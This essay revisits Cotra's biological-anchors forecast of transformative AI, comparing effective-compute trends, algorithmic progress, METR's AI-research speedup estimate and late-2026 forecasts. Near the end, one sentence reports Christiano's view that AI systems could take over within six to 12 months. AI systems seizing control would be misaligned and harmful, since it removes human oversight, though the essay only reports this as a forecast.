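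The two statements from Google could both be true. AI could have become much more useful to the company between October and late November, or it could help engineers release models more often without making capabilities grow faster. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend. For now, there is reasonably good evidence of acceleration at one leading company and no measured evidence of it at another.

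Even so, an effect as large as METR estimates would change the forecast substantially. If AI assistance doubled the number of OOMs that algorithms gain each year, their annual improvement would rise from 3x to 9x. Even with physical computation growing at only Cotra's 1.87x, effective compute would then grow 17x a year, faster than the 13.5x measured before 2025, and the gap in the example would close in six years, in 2031. With an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would improve 4.7x a year and the gap would close in 2033. Both dates depend on the assumptions that METR's index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute and that results on well-specified tasks carry over to a model that could transform the economy. METR has little evidence about the second assumption.

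The acceleration could also grow. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from what he calls a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The extrapolation uses about a year of faster progress, much of it visible only to Anthropic and METR. But if he is even roughly right, no constant growth rate can describe the next few years, and a model built on one will give dates that are too late.

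### One value for each rate

Cotra put nearly all of her uncertainty into the training requirement. Each of her forecasts uses a wide distribution for the requirement, but single values for how long it and the price of computation take to halve. Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident, and that both halving times should be distributions that change over time. He couldn't easily build that into the code, so he widened his personal forecast by hand.

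The effect is greatest for early dates. At Cotra's rates, effective compute reaches about 4×10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2030, so TAI is affordable by then only if the requirement is very low. At the measured rates, it reaches 2×10³² FLOP by mid-2030, which Cotra's rates don't reach until about 2040. If we ignore the ceilings, someone who was sure of the measured rates would therefore give TAI by 2030 the probability that Cotra gave TAI by 2040. That is between her 18% for 2036 and her 46% for 2050, compared with her 8% for 2030.

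A forecaster in 2020 could not have been sure of those rates, but one who gave them a one-in-four chance and otherwise kept Cotra's would have put the probability for 2030 at between 10% and 18%. That is noticeably higher than with Cotra's rates alone, even though the best guess for each growth rate is the same.

Alexander thinks that distributions would also have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and led Cotra to spend more time on it. She had done a similar analysis informally, using her spreadsheet and her aggressive and conservative variants.

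Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model, and its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes running the model on 10,000 samples of its parameters and analyzing how much each one matters. Davidson's central settings still had effective compute growing about 2.5x a year, against a measured 12x. Sampling shows how much the answer changes when an input varies within the range the model's author considers plausible. It doesn't show the effect of a growth rate outside that range, and in 2020 Cotra thought that even the 1.7x a year measured on image classifiers was probably too fast.

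## Whether the input errors explain the late date

Correcting the inputs changes when a developer can afford a given amount of computation, but not whether that amount is enough to train TAI. Cotra's median of about 2050 could therefore be too late because she projected too little growth in the inputs, because she overestimated the computation required, or both. It could also be right. TAI hasn't arrived, so people who call her date late are comparing it with newer forecasts.

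### Today's effective compute and the anchors

Multiplying the compute of today's training runs by six years of algorithmic progress converts it to the units of Cotra's requirement. The multiplier is about 730 if algorithmic progress is 3x a year and about 47,000 if it is 6x a year.

| Physical computation | Effective compute at 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models | 7×10²⁸ | 5×10³⁰ |
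| 5×10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 | 4×10²⁹ | 2×10³¹ |
| 2×10²⁷ FLOP, 100 days on the New Carlisle site | 1.5×10³⁰ | 9×10³¹ |

For the three brain-sized neural networks among Cotra's anchors, the model estimates

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length in seconds × number of training examples

All else being equal, a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second horizon. The medians range from about 10³¹ FLOP for the short-horizon network to about 10³⁸ FLOP for the long-horizon one.

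Grok 4's effective compute is therefore between 1/27 of the short-horizon median requirement and twice that requirement. It is 6.6 to 8.4 orders of magnitude below the long-horizon median.

With her original inputs, Cotra's model reaches 4×10²⁹ FLOP in 2033 and 2×10³¹ in 2037. If we ignore the ceilings, a corrected model should give 2026 the probabilities she gave those years, about 13% and 21%. The largest run a developer could afford, 100 days on New Carlisle, raises them to about 16% and 24%. Cotra's own probability for 2030 was 8%.

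So the corrected model would not have predicted TAI by now, and the absence of TAI is only weak evidence that the compute requirement is high. It does count against the lowest estimates. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, and training Grok 4 took at least 500 times as much, even before allowing for better algorithms.

### Which error moved the date more

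Alexander thinks Cotra got the requirement about right. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, near the average, so dropping all the others would barely change her forecast. He also credits the blogger nostalgebraist with seeing early on that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two roughly guessed numbers. Nostalgebraist worried mainly about Moore's law, but the estimate that mattered turned out to be the one for algorithmic progress.

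A critic who answered Alexander on LessWrong argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Averaging several estimates makes sense if they all measure one thing with random errors, or if a forecaster can't tell which of several sensible possibilities is true, but not if the method that generates them has little connection to the subject. The critic's main example is the evolution anchor. Nematodes, tiny worms, account for more than 90% of its computation, but it is hard to see how the nervous activity of individual worms is relevant to the evolution of human intelligence.

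Alexander's defence against this is only partly convincing. Extreme anchors can cancel out and leave a sensible middle, but with a range of 22 orders of magnitude, the middle could easily have been somewhere else. He concedes that the sensible result may have been luck.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also disagreed with Cotra mainly about the requirement. He kept her framework but replaced its biological estimates with a lower one of his own, and by 2022 he was reportedly arguing for a date about ten years away. His group still takes this approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute required for an AI that can replace a company's programmers, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue.

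These newer anchors come from AI systems instead of brains, but much of the old uncertainty remains. Lifland and his co-authors admit that nobody knows what task length would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length would.

The next table compares the two kinds of error in years, with all ceilings ignored. Its last column starts from Grok 4's effective compute in December 2026 and keeps Cotra's growth rate of 1.87x a year for physical computation, so only algorithmic progress changes.

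| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Date at Cotra's rates | Date with algorithms improving 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP (short-horizon median) | Late 2036 | Late 2028 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | Mid-2044 | Late 2032 |
| 10³⁸ FLOP (long-horizon median) | Mid-2054 | Early 2038 |

For a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by more than 11 years. At Cotra's rates, the requirement would have to be 4.5 orders of magnitude lower to have the same effect. An error in the requirement shifts the date less when effective compute grows faster. Cutting the requirement by three orders of magnitude, to the short-horizon median, brings the date forward by less than eight years at her rates and by only four at the measured rate.

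The same rough method moves the whole model's median from 2052 to about 2036. That supports Alexander's diagnosis relative to the forecasts he was comparing the model with, which ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It doesn't move the median as early as 2027, the year that several forecasters named in November 2026. To expect TAI that soon, a forecaster also has to put the requirement near or below the short-horizon median, as Kokotajlo does.

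### Long tasks and short feedback

Most of the dispute about the requirement is about horizon length. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds but haven't transformed the world. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely, since people can split most long projects into shorter jobs.

His argument against the short horizon mixes up two quantities. METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra's horizon length concerns how long a model waits for feedback *during training*. A language model learning to predict text gets feedback about once per subjective second, and models trained mostly this way now complete tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, although developers now also add a good deal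 of reinforcement learning on longer tasks, which complicates the evidence.

The length of software tasks that AI models could complete grew very quickly in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best model would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, up from about five hours. By late February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

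She also explains why AI agents might not need to reach a time horizon of years. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can split a month of software work fairly well, and teams always divide projects that take years into smaller pieces. If AI agents can do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

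The need to learn new skills efficiently is the best remaining argument for a long horizon. In 2020 Cotra thought that a transformative model would need this ability, and that training it would take many complete attempts at learning something difficult, each lasting hours or more. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

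### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to discover methods that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent, just as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. He thought that if deep learning couldn't produce transformative AI until the 2050s, people would probably find another way to do it first.

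Alexander replies that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. The LessWrong critic counts reasoning models as a break, but a one-time gain of about two years is hardly a break.

Smooth trends count in favour of Cotra's inputs, but Yudkowsky mainly objected to inferring a training requirement from brains, and smooth trends can't show that this inference was sound. His earlier date doesn't prove his reasons either, because most of the progress so far came from the methods that Cotra extrapolated, not from a replacement for them.

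Karnofsky treats the model as a way to put bounds on the date of TAI instead of pinpointing it. Used this way, it can support the claims that TAI is more likely than not this century and that the chance by 2036 is at least 10%. Both claims hold even with very large errors in the inputs, and correcting the inputs strengthens them.

Bounds this loose are little help in deciding what to do in the next five years, and readers also remembered the median. The LessWrong critic thinks the report probably made effective altruists' policies worse, presumably because it encouraged them to plan for a later date. That would be a fair complaint about how people used the model, and Karnofsky's reading doesn't address it.

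### Cotra's change of mind

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI (TAI) from about 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Corrected trends explain little of the change, and her higher figure for computation per dollar accounts for only about two and a half years of it. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

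Her most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help develop the remaining capabilities. For example, if human researchers alone would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and these systems made the field ten times faster, it would take only one year.

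The lower bar also shortened the horizon. AI research offers plenty of code to learn from and quick tests of whether an idea works, so Cotra no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills efficiently. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of the brain would be enough. For her short-horizon anchor, she had assumed between 1 and 1,000 seconds per piece of feedback, with a midpoint of about 32, while a language model needs about one second. Dividing the short-horizon median by 32 gives a requirement of 3×10²⁹ FLOP, which is almost exactly Grok 4's effective compute if algorithmic progress is 3x a year.

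She listed smaller reasons as well:

- Deep learning had gone on improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.
- Profits from AI would probably draw more money into research, and AI systems might do part of the research themselves.

Some of the evidence pushed Cotra toward a later date. Her 2020 model assumed that a network ten times larger needs 6.3 times as much data, but the Chinchilla results suggested that it needs ten times as much. Readers objected that a better training method should not delay AI. The new method takes more computation to train a network of a given size, such as that of a brain, but less to reach a given level of performance. Because her model fixed the size, it treated the improvement as a reason for delay.

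She was also surprised that language models had so few valuable commercial uses. That reason no longer applies, because by December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year, well above the $17 billion she had predicted twelve months earlier.

Cotra's revision is good evidence for Kokotajlo's side of the argument, because it shows how far a change to the requirement can move the date by itself. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 without a correction to the largest input error. But the two medians are for different events, which explains part of the difference.

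Cotra's latest statements point to an even earlier date. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI could nearly fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In November she responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In her view, this was the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and naively extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year.

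Cotra argues that for AI progress to double in pace, the people doing the research must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation, and AI assistance speeds up only the work on algorithms. If algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, and Cotra estimates that labour would have to be four to nine times as fast.

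She raises this to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each step is uncertain and such self-reports can be unreliable.

### The defence from economic growth

One reply in the debate over Alexander's retrospective is that a date near 2050 hasn't been refuted. Cotra defined transformative AI by world economic growth of 20–30% a year, and growth in 2026 was still in the single digits. AI systems can write most of a company's code and prove famous theorems without raising growth close to that threshold.

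AI could surpass experts long before it transforms the economy. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect general AI very early but its effects on the physical world very late. To make the disagreement concrete, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who answer "two" expect a very different economy from people who answer "a hundred", even if they agree on when AI will reach that level.

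The growth threshold is a weaker defence of the 2050 date than it seems, though. The definition requires only that a system *would* cause such growth if people used it wherever it was profitable, so slow adoption doesn't postpone the model's date. If a company trained such a system in 2030 and regulators or cautious managers kept it out of most workplaces until 2050, Cotra's median would still have been 20 years too late. Delays that governments impose on training wouldn't support the 2050 date either, because she didn't try to model events that halt AI research.

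The defence works only if software that outperforms every expert still couldn't produce 20–30% growth when fully used, perhaps because it takes too long to build factories and power plants and run experiments. In that case TAI would also require capable robots or something else that today's models lack, and the requirement would be higher than benchmark results suggest. Growth statistics for 2026 aren't enough to tell this apart from slow adoption.

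Cotra herself doesn't seem to rely on this defence. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, Wilbin (2026) quotes her as seeing a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers. That would take about 10,000 years of progress at the past pace, so TAI would have to arrive well before 2050.

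### The forecasts of late 2026

METR's report led several forecasters to change their dates within weeks. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, made the largest revision. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means a system good enough that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than give up AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

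| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Computation for TAI becomes affordable | Median about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | TAI, with a lower bar | Median about 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
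| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI assistance is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then used several simple methods to estimate when AI will become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives a date between July and the end of 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle gives late 2027, and extending the speedups that staff report gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7x speedup, the median was February 2027.

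The agreement between these results is less impressive than it seems. Most of them start from the same short period of fast progress at one company, and the public can't see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their model had also just predicted far too little progress, and they haven't settled on the reason.

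Others moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, whose advice helped shape Cotra's 2022 revision, thinks that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Erdil, who co-wrote the 2022 study of progress in image classifiers, is the most useful dissenter because he accepts much of the same evidence. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected, and that neither thinks 20% is very far from 50%.

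Events in 2027 should help show which of these views is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If Kokotajlo is right, TAI will arrive when the largest run's effective compute is around 2×10³⁰ FLOP at 3x a year. Cotra's requirement would then have been far too high, and the errors in her inputs would explain only part of why her date was too late.

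If Alexander is right, AI should keep improving roughly in step with effective compute and become transformative between 10³² and 10³⁵ FLOP, a range effective compute would reach between about 2030 and 2034. A sudden jump in ability would support Yudkowsky's objection if neither more computation nor the usual rate of algorithmic progress could explain it. People who defend the original date by pointing to the model's definition of transformative AI should expect ordinary economic growth to continue even where companies freely use expert-level AI for every profitable task it can do.
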